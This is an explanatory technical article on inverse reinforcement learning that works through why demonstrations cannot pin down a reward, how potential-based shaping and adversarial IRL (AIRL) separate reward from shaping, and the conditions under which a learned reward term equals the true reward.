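# Separating reward from shaping in rewards learned from demonstrations

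## What is a learned reward, and why can demonstrations not settle it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act in ways that maximise a numerical score called the reward. Normally a person has to write down the reward before training starts, which is easy for a board game but hard for most of what people do well, such as driving in traffic. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would score well. The function it finds is called a learned reward.

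*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the costs behind it, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from people's choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives present-day examples of people who have a record of decisions but not of the rewards behind them: a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots.

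They also all face the same obstacle, because many different rewards fit the same log. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that two rewards can induce the same expert behaviour, and then no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. For the most common model of the demonstrator, the set of rewards that fit has an exact description, which a world with two states is enough to show.

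### A world with two states

An environment has states, the situations an agent can be in, and actions, the things it can do in them. The dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state s' from the current state s and the action a. A reward function r gives a number for each step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, so the agent's total reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

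Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". "Stay" keeps the agent in its current state, and "switch" moves it to the other. The agent earns 0 in A and 1 in B, whichever action it takes. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

A perfectly rational agent in this world switches out of A and stays in B. An observer learns very little about the reward from this, because any reward that is higher for B than for A would produce the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is also consistent with it, since every action is then optimal. Cao and colleagues mention the zero reward as one of the pathologies of the original problem.

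Most current work therefore assumes that the demonstrator's choices are slightly random. A soft-optimal policy maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, where entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choice over the actions. Better actions are then more likely, but none has probability zero. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the bonus is useful in practice because it lets researchers model a demonstrator's poor choices as random mistakes, which humans make often.

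Two quantities describe such an agent. V(s) is the soft value of a state, the discounted total of reward and entropy bonus that the agent expects from there on. Q(s,a) is the same total when the first action is a, without the bonus for that first choice. They satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

E stands for the average over possible next states. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum, and it comes straight from the bonus: if an agent picks probabilities to maximise its average Q plus entropy, the best it can achieve is exactly this expression. The probabilities that achieve it are proportional to exp Q(s,a). Dividing by their sum, which is exp V(s), gives π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), or

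log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the soft advantage of the action. (These formulas give the entropy bonus a weight of 1. With a weight λ, the soft advantage is λ log π.)

In the two-state world the equations have a closed-form solution. Since the reward depends only on the state and both states lead to the same two states, V(B) is 1 more than V(A). Substituting that into the second equation gives V(A) = 2 log(1 + e^0.5), which is about 1.948, so V(B) is about 2.948. Of the 1.948, roughly 0.62 is reward and 1.33 is entropy bonus. From A, the action "switch" has a Q of 0.5 × 2.948 = 1.474, so its log-probability is 1.474 − 1.948 = −0.474 and its probability is about 0.62. The action "stay" has log-probability −0.974 and probability 0.38. From B the two probabilities are swapped, so from either state the agent ends up in B after its next action with probability 0.62.

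An observer who watches this agent for unlimited time can learn the dynamics and the probability of every action in every state by counting, and can learn nothing else. By the last equation, this information determines Q − V, but not Q or V separately. Cao and colleagues explain that the problem arises because Q combines the immediate reward with preferences over future states. An agent in A may switch because switching itself is rewarded or because B is a good state to be in, and the observer would record the same behavior in either case.

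### Potentials that cancel

One way to produce rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well has been known since 1999, from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Shaping can go wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a bicycle on a line of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +100. Somebody then adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives +2 and a move back −1, so each round trip earns 1, and riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a similar problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist, rewarded for driving towards the goal and not punished for driving away, went round in circles near the start.

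The repair is to charge for the move back what the move forward paid. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the intuition for the undiscounted case: round any closed loop of states, the extra rewards must add up to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward of each step the shaping term

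γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current one. Optimal behaviour does not change. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the added terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. As the trajectory grows longer the factor in front of the last potential shrinks to nothing, and what remains is −Φ(s₀). The agent has no influence over where it starts, so every course of action open to it loses the same amount. (Where a task can end early, the potential of the end state has to be zero, or the leftover would depend on when and where the agent stopped.)

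Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, shaping by a potential is the only change that is safe when the dynamics are unknown. Any other change leads to worse behaviour in some environment.

Their theorem concerns perfectly optimal agents. Gleave and Toyer prove the same for soft-optimal ones. Suppose Q and V solve the soft Bellman equations for the original reward. Then Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V(s) − Φ(s) solve them for the shaped reward. The new value follows from the new Q because subtracting the same number from every Q in a state lowers the smoothed maximum by that number. The first equation also holds, because the shaping term contributes γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and the lower value of the next state contributes −γΦ(s'), which together leave −Φ(s), the change in Q. Since γ is below 1, this is the only solution. Q and V both drop by Φ(s), so their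 difference and every action probability stay the same. The argument does not depend on the dynamics.

Doubling the reward doesn't change how a perfectly optimal agent behaves, but it makes a soft-optimal agent less random, because the entropy bonus then weighs less against the reward. In the two-state world, doubling the reward of B to 2 raises the probability of heading there from 0.62 to 0.73. An observer who knows the weight of the entropy bonus can therefore infer something about the size of the rewards from how random the demonstrator is.

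### One reward for every value function

Shaping shows that many rewards fit. Cao and colleagues showed which ones do, for a soft-optimal demonstrator in one environment. Their Theorem 1 fixes the dynamics, the discount factor and a policy π that gives every action some probability. Now pick any function v of the state whatsoever. There is exactly one reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is the soft value function, namely

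rᵥ(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')].

To check this, we assume the value function is v and compute Q from this reward. The last term cancels the discounted value of the next state, which leaves Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of Q over the actions is v(s) plus the logarithm of the summed probabilities. The probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm is zero and the value is v(s), as assumed. Q − V is then log π(a|s), as required. Conversely, any reward that produces π has some value function V, and rearranging the soft Bellman equations puts that reward in the form above with v = V, so the form covers every reward that produces π.

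So the behaviour does not determine the value function, which an observer would need in order to separate present reward from future prospects. Cao and colleagues give a count that makes this plausible without algebra. With n states and k actions, a reward has n × k numbers, but a policy has only n × (k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The difference is n, one free number per state. Adding the same constant to v everywhere only adds a constant to the reward, which is harmless, so n − 1 of the free numbers matter, or 99 in a grid of 100 cells.

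The two-state world has four reward entries and two free numbers. The three rewards below, all from its family, make the agent head for B with exactly the same probability, 0.62.

| Chosen values v(A), v(B) | "stay" in A | "switch" in A | "stay" in B | "switch" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.948, 2.948 (the true soft values) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | −0.974 | −0.474 | −0.474 | −0.974 |
| 2.948, 1.948 (the true values exchanged) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

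The first row is the true reward. The second is log π, because if future value is zero in every state, the action probabilities must come entirely from the immediate rewards. In the third, state A has a higher value than B, and no action in B gives a higher reward than any action in A. The agent still leaves A most of the time because leaving gives a reward of 1.5.

Economists had the essential result earlier. Kang credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, a model of people's decisions over time that is mathematically the same as soft-optimal behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains how the result affects fitting a reward to data. A potential shifts the scores of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the likelihood of the demonstrations is flat in those directions and an optimiser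 has no gradient to follow. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains the same family of rewards and then selects one member by a least-squares rule. This makes the answer unique, but only by convention, since the demonstrations don't favour that member over the others. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions and adds a second kind of freedom, in that the reward can take any value in places the demonstrator never visits.

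### What happens when the actions change their effects

None of this does any harm as long as the environment stays the same, because an agent trained on any row of the table will behave exactly like the demonstrator. But suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "stay" moves the agent to the other state and "switch" leaves it where it is.

With the true reward, the agent adapts. B is still worth 1 and A is still worth 0, and both can still be reached from either state, so the soft values are unchanged. The agent uses the other button and heads for B 62% of the time.

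With log π as the reward, the agent does not adapt. This reward gives −0.474 for "switch" in A and −0.974 for "stay" in A, regardless of what those actions now do. The value function is still zero everywhere, since the check in the previous section used only the fact that probabilities sum to 1. So in A the agent picks "switch" with probability 0.62, which now keeps it in A, and in B it picks "stay" with probability 0.62, which now takes it to A. It therefore spends 38% of its time in B, compared with 50% for an agent that chooses actions by coin toss. The third reward in the table does even worse. Solving the soft Bellman equations with that reward in the rewired world gives an agent that goes to A about 82% of the time.

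The same argument holds under any dynamics. Zero always solves the value equation, so optimizing log π as a reward reproduces the demonstrator's action frequencies. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call log π a valid reward but a "heavily *entangled*" one, because it scores each action by what was best in the training environment.

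Shaping is safe under all dynamics, by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, when the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. This condition resolves an apparent contradiction with log π, which by the soft Bellman equations equals r(s) + γE[V(s')] − V(s), the true reward shaped with V as its potential. Written as a function of the state reached, the second row of the table gives a reward of −0.474 for arriving in B and −0.974 for arriving in A. This reward survives the rewiring, and an agent trained on it goes to B 62% of the time. Written as a function of state and action, the same four numbers depend on the old dynamics, because the reward for "switch" in A includes the potential of B, where "switch" used to lead.

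Demonstrations recorded before the rewiring cannot decide between these two versions. Every "switch" in A led to B then, so the two versions agree on every step that anyone could have recorded. They disagree only about steps that were impossible then, such as choosing "stay" in A and ending up in B. Skalse and colleagues list this among the ambiguities of rewards that depend on the next state, since such a reward can take any value on impossible transitions.

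### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a true reward and a set of dynamics, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. log π lacks this property. In the two-state world, with the original and rewired dynamics as the set, the reward in the first row of the table is disentangled, but the other two, as functions of state and action, are not.

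Whether a reward counts as disentangled depends on the set of environments considered. If the set contains only the training environment, every reward in Cao and colleagues' family is disentangled, so the term distinguishes nothing. The definition becomes stricter as environments are added. A disentangled reward must produce the right behaviour in every environment in the set, but it doesn't have to equal the true reward. It can differ by a constant or by a shaping term that depends on the state actually reached. Fu and colleagues' method aims for such a reward by learning a score of the form g + γh(s') − h(s), where h is a separate term for the potential, in the hope that g will contain only the reward.

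One reason to want such a reward is that it can, in principle, be reused with a new robot or in a new building, where an agent learns afresh how to earn it. A policy copied from demonstrations is tied to the body and surroundings in which they were recorded. Cao and colleagues connect this to an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People adapt their decision rules to the conditions they live under, so a model fitted to those rules stops predicting their behavior when a government changes the conditions. Forecasting what people will do under a new government policy requires knowing what they want. The agent that kept pressing "switch" in A is a simple example of the same problem.

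The other reason is to find out what the demonstrator wanted, whether or not anyone trains a new agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this use from imitation. Whether the inferred preferences are the real ones matters little for imitation, as long as they help with copying, but it matters a great deal for understanding an animal's or a person's motives. The third reward in the table fits the data perfectly, but someone who relied on it would report that the demonstrator prefers A, enjoys leaving it, and is penalized for returning, when the demonstrator just likes B.

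## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning separate reward from shaping?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from those of a learning agent. The classifier uses a score that adds two terms, a reward term that depends only on the current state and a shaping term built from a learned potential. Training fits only their sum, so any separation has to come from limits on what each term can depend on. Most of the method is older than this separation, and it is easier to follow in the order researchers developed it.

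### Matching the demonstrator's averages

The soft-optimal demonstrator comes from maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a step such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb. As Gleave and Toyer present it, the method looks for a policy whose average features equal the demonstrator's. Many policies may meet this condition, so the method selects the one with the most entropy in its choices. ("Causal" means that only the agent's own randomness counts, not the environment's.) This constrained problem has one Lagrange multiplier per feature, and the multipliers are the weights of a reward for which the selected policy is soft-optimal.

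Suppose an observer of the two-state world knows that being in B is the only feature that matters and wants to find its weight. At weight 0, the soft-optimal agent heads for B half the time, while the demonstrator does so 62% of the time, so the observer raises the weight. At weight 2, the agent heads for B 73% of the time, which is too often, so the observer lowers the weight, which settles at 1. The gap between the demonstrator's average and the agent's is also the gradient of the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, so a similar rule works when a neural network replaces the weighted sum.

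Every adjustment of the weights requires a new soft-optimal policy, and computing one exactly requires the dynamics and a pass over all the states. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the computation for one sweep of the standard method scales with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. If d numbers describe a state and each can take N values, there are N^d states. A robot with ten joint readings that can each take ten values has ten billion states.

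If actions have fixed outcomes, the model gives each trajectory τ a probability of exp R(τ)/Z, where R(τ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp R over all possible trajectories. Computing Z is infeasible for a robot, but sampling can estimate it without the sweep. The samples can come from another policy if each trajectory is weighted to correct for how likely that policy was to produce it. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel proposed in 2016, improves the sampling policy with a few steps of reinforcement learning after each change of the reward, so that it keeps producing the trajectories that matter for the estimate. The estimate becomes very noisy when the sampler misses high-reward trajectories, so the method also adds the demonstrations to the sample.

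### Classifying whole trajectories

Later that year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that this procedure is a special case of something that machine learning researchers were already using to produce images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two models in competition. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated samples and outputs the probability D that a given one is real. If real samples have density p and generated ones have density q, the best possible discriminator outputs

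D = p / (p + q).

An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole ratio, and relearn it whenever the generator changes. In IRL the generator is a policy whose action probabilities are known. Finn and colleagues therefore insert the known q into the formula and let the discriminator learn only p, which they write as exp R(τ)/Z. The best R no longer depends on the generator. They prove that training this discriminator follows the same gradient as maximum entropy IRL, with Z estimated as in guided cost learning, and that the generator maximizes the learned reward plus entropy.

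Their paper was theoretical. Fu and colleagues ran what they believe were the first experiments with its method, and found that a discriminator over whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy little to learn from. Such a discriminator gets only one positive example from each demonstration, however many steps the demonstration contains. With 50 demonstrations of Swimmer, a simulated swimming body, the method scored −10.6, compared with −11.5 for random actions and 141.1 for the expert.

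### A classifier with no reward in it

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) wanted to learn a policy, not a reward, and called the usual route of IRL followed by reinforcement learning indirect and slow. GAIL trains an ordinary discriminator D(s,a) on single state-action pairs and rewards the policy for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

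*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the IRL problem underlying GAIL as a search for a cost function under which the expert does better than any other policy, with a penalty on the cost function. For the penalty that GAIL uses, the search reduces to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's occupancy and the expert's. A policy's occupancy is how often it takes each action in each state, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

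As a way of copying behaviour this works well. On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, Fu and colleagues measured a score of 1,358.7 for GAIL against 1,537.9 for the expert. The discriminator is of no use afterwards, however. Kang derives what it converges to:

log D − log(1 − D) = log (expert's occupancy / policy's occupancy).

Once the policy matches the expert, the ratio is 1 and D is 0.5 for every state and action. A new agent trained from scratch with this discriminator as its reward would have no reason to prefer one action over another. Stopping earlier would not help much, because the discriminator would then describe how the expert differs from one particular half-trained policy. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that Ho and Ermon deliberately bypassed the reward and so did not analyze it.

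### The training loop

AIRL judges single steps, like GAIL, and builds the policy's known probabilities into the discriminator, like Finn and colleagues. In its basic version the discriminator is

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where f is the learned score and π is the current policy. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run π in the environment and record what it does.
2. Adjust f by logistic regression, so that D is high on the demonstrator's steps and low on the policy's.
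3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve π on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

For the fourth step, Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The method doesn't require knowledge of the dynamics, but it does require being able to run the policy. Kang points out that this rules the method out where only a log exists, such as a hospital's records of past treatment decisions.

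The reward in the third step looks arbitrary, but it simplifies. Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the common denominator and leaves exp f / π, so

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π over the policy's own choices is its entropy. A policy that maximises the sum of these rewards is therefore maximising f plus an entropy bonus, which is the soft-optimal problem with f as the reward. (Fu and colleagues print the reward with its sign reversed where they describe the trajectory version. Their appendix has it the right way round.)

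In the two-state world, suppose the policy still chooses each action in state A with probability π = 0.5, while f for "switch" has already reached −0.474, the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of 0.62. Then D = 0.62/(0.62 + 0.5), so the discriminator assigns a probability of about 0.55 to a "switch" having come from the demonstrator. The policy's reward for "switch" is log(0.62/0.5), about 0.22. If f for "stay" has reached −0.974, the reward for "stay" is about −0.28. The policy therefore shifts towards "switch", and the reward for "switch" shrinks as its probability rises, reaching zero at 0.62. If the policy overshot to 0.7, the reward would be about −0.12 and would push the probability back down.

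### Where the score ends up

The end point of this process follows from GAN theory. The best discriminator for a given policy has a loss of log 4 minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the demonstrator's steps and the policy's. The policy gains from a high loss, and the loss is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when the policy behaves exactly like the demonstrator. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so D is 1/2 for every step.

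So far this is the same as GAIL. But in AIRL the discriminator equals 1/2 only if exp f(s,a) = π(a|s), and π is now the demonstrator's policy. Hence

f(s,a) = log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where the second equality holds because the demonstrator is soft-optimal. The learned score is the soft advantage. The classifier's output has become constant, as in GAIL, but the score inside it has not, because it has to cancel a π that differs from action to action. The policy's own reward, f − log π, is zero for every action at this point, so nothing pushes the policy to change.

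The extra structure reduced imitation performance only slightly. Fu and colleagues report that AIRL scored 1,238.6 on Ant, somewhat below GAIL, and 139.1 on Swimmer, where GAIL scored 140.2.

Kang remarks that the result contains no new information. An economist would estimate the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities directly from how often people choose each option, without an adversary. If AIRL stopped here, it would be an elaborate way to compute this entangled reward, though one that works in large and continuous state spaces. Fu and colleagues added a restriction on the form of f.

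### Splitting the score

The function f has to depend on the action as well as the state because, as Gleave and Toyer explain, it must be able to represent the soft advantage, which differs between actions. In state A of the two-state world, f would have to equal −0.474 for "switch" and −0.974 for "stay", but a function of the state alone has only one value in A. Restricting f to the state would stop it from rewarding particular actions, but the discriminator could then never reach its optimum.

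Fu and colleagues therefore let the score depend on the next state as well, but only through a shaping term:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The discriminator keeps its form, with this f replacing the old one. Both g and h are functions of a single state, and training adjusts them together. The action can affect the score only through the next state. If actions have fixed outcomes and the true reward depends only on the state, the soft advantage has exactly this form, with the true reward as g and the soft value function as h. In the two-state world, with V(A) = 1.948, V(B) = 2.948 and γ = 0.5, the terms add up as follows.

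| Step | g(s) | γh(s') | −h(s) | Score f | Probability exp f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "switch" in A, to B | 0 | 1.474 | −1.948 | −0.474 | 0.62 |
| "stay" in A, to A | 0 | 0.974 | −1.948 | −0.974 | 0.38 |
| "stay" in B, to B | 1 | 1.474 | −2.948 | −0.474 | 0.62 |
| "switch" in B, to A | 1 | 0.974 | −2.948 | −0.974 | 0.38 |

The last two columns contain only what an observer could have counted. The g column contains the reward separated from shaping. The demonstrations determine g indirectly, by first fixing the potential h. The two actions in A have the same g(A) and h(A), so these cancel in the difference between their scores. That difference is 0.5 and must equal 0.5 × (h(B) − h(A)), so h(B) − h(A) is 1, the true difference in value. Once h is known up to a constant, g must supply the rest of each score, so g(B) is 1 more than g(A). Fu and colleagues prove more generally that g equals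 the true reward up to a constant, provided that the reward depends only on the state, each action has a fixed outcome, and the dynamics link the states closely enough.

Fu and colleagues introduce the split with a reward term g(s,a), which depends on the state and the action, but their proof requires g(s), which depends only on the state. If g can depend on the action, it can equal log π, with h equal to zero everywhere, and the discriminator will do just as well as with the true reward. Fu and colleagues did use g(s,a) for the imitation scores above, where they didn't need the reward afterwards.

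### How Fu and colleagues built it

For small environments with a list of states, g and h are tables with one entry per state. For simulated bodies, Fu and colleagues made g a linear function and h a two-layer neural network. A linear g(s) is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state, such as positions and velocities, so nearly all the flexibility of the score is in the potential. This probably helps keep complicated shaping out of the reward term, because a weighted sum can't represent it, but g couldn't represent a complicated reward either. Fu and colleagues say they chose their settings by a grid search, and they offer no theoretical argument for this one.

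Fu and colleagues also added steps from the previous 20 rounds to the discriminator's negative examples. A discriminator trained only to distinguish the latest policy's steps from the demonstrator's can stop giving low scores to the clumsy behaviour of earlier policies. This doesn't affect the policy in training, which no longer behaves that way. But a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward starts out clumsy, and the reward may no longer discourage what it does. Fu and colleagues describe adding the older steps as a partial remedy. Finn and colleagues mention a similar practice in robotics, where new samples are hard to collect, and point out that the density q should then be that of the mixture of old policies. The argument for D = 1/2 assumes that the negative examples come from the current policy, so when they span 20 rounds, it applies only once the policy has stopped changing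 for that long.

The weight of the entropy bonus also departs from the theory in some experiments. The derivation sets it to 1, but Fu and colleagues list 1.0 only for their maze task and 0.1 for Ant, Swimmer and Half-Cheetah, a simulated running body.

### Two approximations in the derivation

The log-odds that a whole trajectory came from the demonstrator are the sum of f − log π over its steps, plus a constant. AIRL uses one term of that sum as the log-odds for a single step. Kang calls the result a local surrogate for the trajectory classifier. It is only an approximation for single steps, because an exact classifier would also use how often the demonstrator and the policy each visit a state.

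In the two-state world, the coin-tossing policy spends half its time in each state, but the demonstrator spends 62% of its time in B, so being in B is evidence that the data came from the demonstrator. The best discriminator uses that evidence, which it can only include in f. The score for "stay" in B becomes −0.474 + log(0.62/0.5), about −0.255, and the score for "switch" in A becomes −0.474 + log(0.38/0.5), about −0.755, although the demonstrator chooses both with the same probability. Splitting these scores into g and h gives a reward term in which B is worth 1.5 more than A, when the true difference is 1. The error disappears as the policy approaches the demonstrator and visits each state as often as the demonstrator does. If training stops before that, part of the error stays in g.

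The second approximation concerns discounting, which Fu and colleagues leave out of the derivation of their training rule "for simplicity". Gleave and Toyer prove that, in an environment with fixed outcomes and no discounting, the discriminator's gradient points in the same direction as that of maximum entropy IRL if f is already the soft advantage of some reward and π is the soft-optimal policy for that reward. With discounting, the two gradients differ because maximum entropy IRL multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ, whereas the discriminator's loss counts all steps equally. At γ = 0.99, for example, maximum entropy IRL gives the hundredth step about 37% of the weight of the first. People still routinely use AIRL on discounted problems. Gleave and Toyer add that f is not guaranteed to be a soft advantage at any point during training, so they take their theorem as a reason why the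 method often works and not as a proof that it converges.

The discount does not affect the ideal end point, because a policy that copies the demonstrator exactly is indistinguishable from it under any weighting of the steps. The discount does affect training before that point. It also affects the result if g and h are too simple to reproduce the soft advantage exactly, as a linear g may well be, because some steps will then fit badly and the weighting determines which.

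## When does the reward term equal the true reward?

At the ideal end point of training, the learned score equals the soft advantage on every step. That alone does not make g the true reward, because many pairs of g and h add up to the same score. Fu and colleagues gave conditions under which g can differ from the true reward only by a constant. Gleave and Toyer wrote out the proof in more detail, and Kang worked out how the constants in g and h are related. The theorem has five assumptions:

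1. The true reward r depends only on the current state.
2. The reward term g also depends only on the current state.
3. The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in each state has one fixed outcome.
4. The dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition. Two states are directly linked if there is a state from which the agent can reach either of them in one step, and chains of such links must join all the states.
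5. Training has reached the exact optimum, so g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) equals the soft advantage on every possible step.

If all five hold and γ is above zero, there is a number c such that, for every state s,

h(s) = V(s) + c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

So h is the soft value function and g is the true reward, each up to a constant. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state does not change behaviour under any dynamics, so a reward term that meets the conditions is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

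### The proof

When the reward depends only on the state and outcomes are fixed, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). By the fifth assumption, the learned score equals it:

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Let Δ(s) = h(s) − V(s) be the error in the potential and δ(s) = g(s) − r(s) the error in the reward term. Moving everything about the current state to one side gives

γΔ(s') = Δ(s) − δ(s).

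The right-hand side depends only on the current state s, so the left-hand side must be the same for every next state the agent could reach from s, whichever action it takes. The potential therefore has the same error in any two states that share a predecessor.

If x and y share one predecessor, and y and z share another, then Δ(x) = Δ(y) = Δ(z), even if no single state leads to both x and z. By the fourth assumption, chains of shared predecessors connect all the states, so Δ equals a constant c everywhere. Substituting c into the equation gives γc = c − δ(s), so δ(s) = (1 − γ)c in every state, which completes the proof.

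If g could depend on the action, the right-hand side would vary with the action too, and two next states of s could have different errors. If outcomes were random, the left-hand side would contain an average of Δ over several next states, and equal averages do not imply equal errors. The value of γ must be above zero because an agent that ignores the future chooses all actions equally often when the reward depends only on the state, so its behaviour contains no information about the reward.

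### What the two-state world leaves open

In the two-state world, the demonstrations determine only the differences h(B) − h(A) and g(B) − g(A), which are both 1, and leave the overall level free. If h(A) is 1.948, its true value, then g(A) is 0 and g(B) is 1. If h(A) is 0, then c is −1.948, g(A) is −0.974 and g(B) is 0.026. In this second case, g is too low by 0.974 in both states, which is half the size of c, as the theorem requires for γ = 0.5.

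The two actions in A are enough to fix h(B) − h(A), and the two actions in B give the same value, which is a check on the first assumption. If the demonstrator had headed for B 62% of the time from A but 70% of the time from B, the choices in A would require h(B) − h(A) = 1 and the choices in B would require 1.69, so no state-only reward could explain the behaviour of a soft-optimal agent. Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, a state-only reward fits the behaviour if and only if a single potential satisfies the comparisons between actions in every state. Passing the check does not show that the true reward is state-only, because the action-dependent reward log π produces the same behaviour here as the true reward.

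The free constant matters in one situation, when a task can end early. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches an exit, where the task ends. If g is 2 too high, each step gives +1 instead, and an agent trained on g will avoid the exit. The theorem still covers this case if having exited is treated as a state with its own reward, because g then adds the extra 2 at every step there too, forever, and exiting is as attractive as before. But Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL's data stop just before this final state, so the discriminator cannot learn a reward for it. Anyone who reuses g in a task that can end early has to set the constant some other way.

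### What the links require

Two states can be reachable from each other without being linked. Gleave and Toyer give the example of two states, A and B, in which every action moves the agent to the other state. No state has both A and B as possible next states, so they are not linked. If the agent can also stay put, both are possible next states of A, which links them. The world with "stay" and "switch" has that option, which is why its demonstrations fix h(B) − h(A).

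Cao and colleagues give an equivalent description that makes failures easier to recognise. The condition fails if some states have a property that others lack, and the current state alone determines whether the next state will have it. Demonstrations reveal preferences only through choices, and in this case the demonstrator can never choose whether the next state has the property.

Cao and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary. With fixed outcomes, a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Because this result concerns the demonstrations rather than any particular algorithm, replacing AIRL with a better method will not help when the condition fails, unless the new method uses further information. Cao and colleagues consider the name "decomposable" unfortunate, since the condition holds when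 the states do not split into separate groups, and they use "reward-decomposable" instead.

The simplest failure involves a state that the agent can never enter, such as a starting position to which it cannot return. No state leads there, so it shares no predecessor with any other state. Its potential enters the equations only through the difference between its g and its h, so raising both by 5 leaves every score unchanged. Cao and colleagues observe that the agent leaves such a state at once and never comes back, so the state's reward cannot affect any decision. That reward could affect decisions in a new building where the agent can walk back to the start, because a reward term that is 5 too high there might keep the agent at the front door. Gleave and Toyer's definition rules out such states automatically. Kang defines links only among states that have a predecessor, and therefore also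 requires every state to have one.

### The checkerboard

Gleave and Toyer's other example is a grid with squares coloured like a checkerboard, on which every action moves the agent one square left, right, up or down. Every move therefore ends on a square of the opposite colour. Two squares can share a predecessor only if they are the same colour, so the links split the squares into two separate groups, one white and one black.

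This happens even though the demonstrations contain plenty of information. A 10-by-10 board has 360 moves, and comparing the moves available in each square gives 260 equations between potentials. Fixing the potential up to a constant requires 99 independent equations, but only 98 of the 260 are independent, because none of them relates a white square to a black one.

Now suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 higher on every white square and 0.9 lower on every black square. Whatever route it takes, an agent that starts on white collects an extra 1, then −0.9, then 1, and so on, which adds up to 1 after discounting. An agent that starts on black collects −0.9 first, and its extras add up to 0. The total depends only on the starting square, so the agent behaves just as it did before. AIRL can reproduce the demonstrator perfectly with this pattern in g, as long as h is also 1 too high on the white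 squares. The demonstrations don't limit the pattern's size or determine its sign, so adding 100 and −90 would fit equally well, as would reversing the signs.

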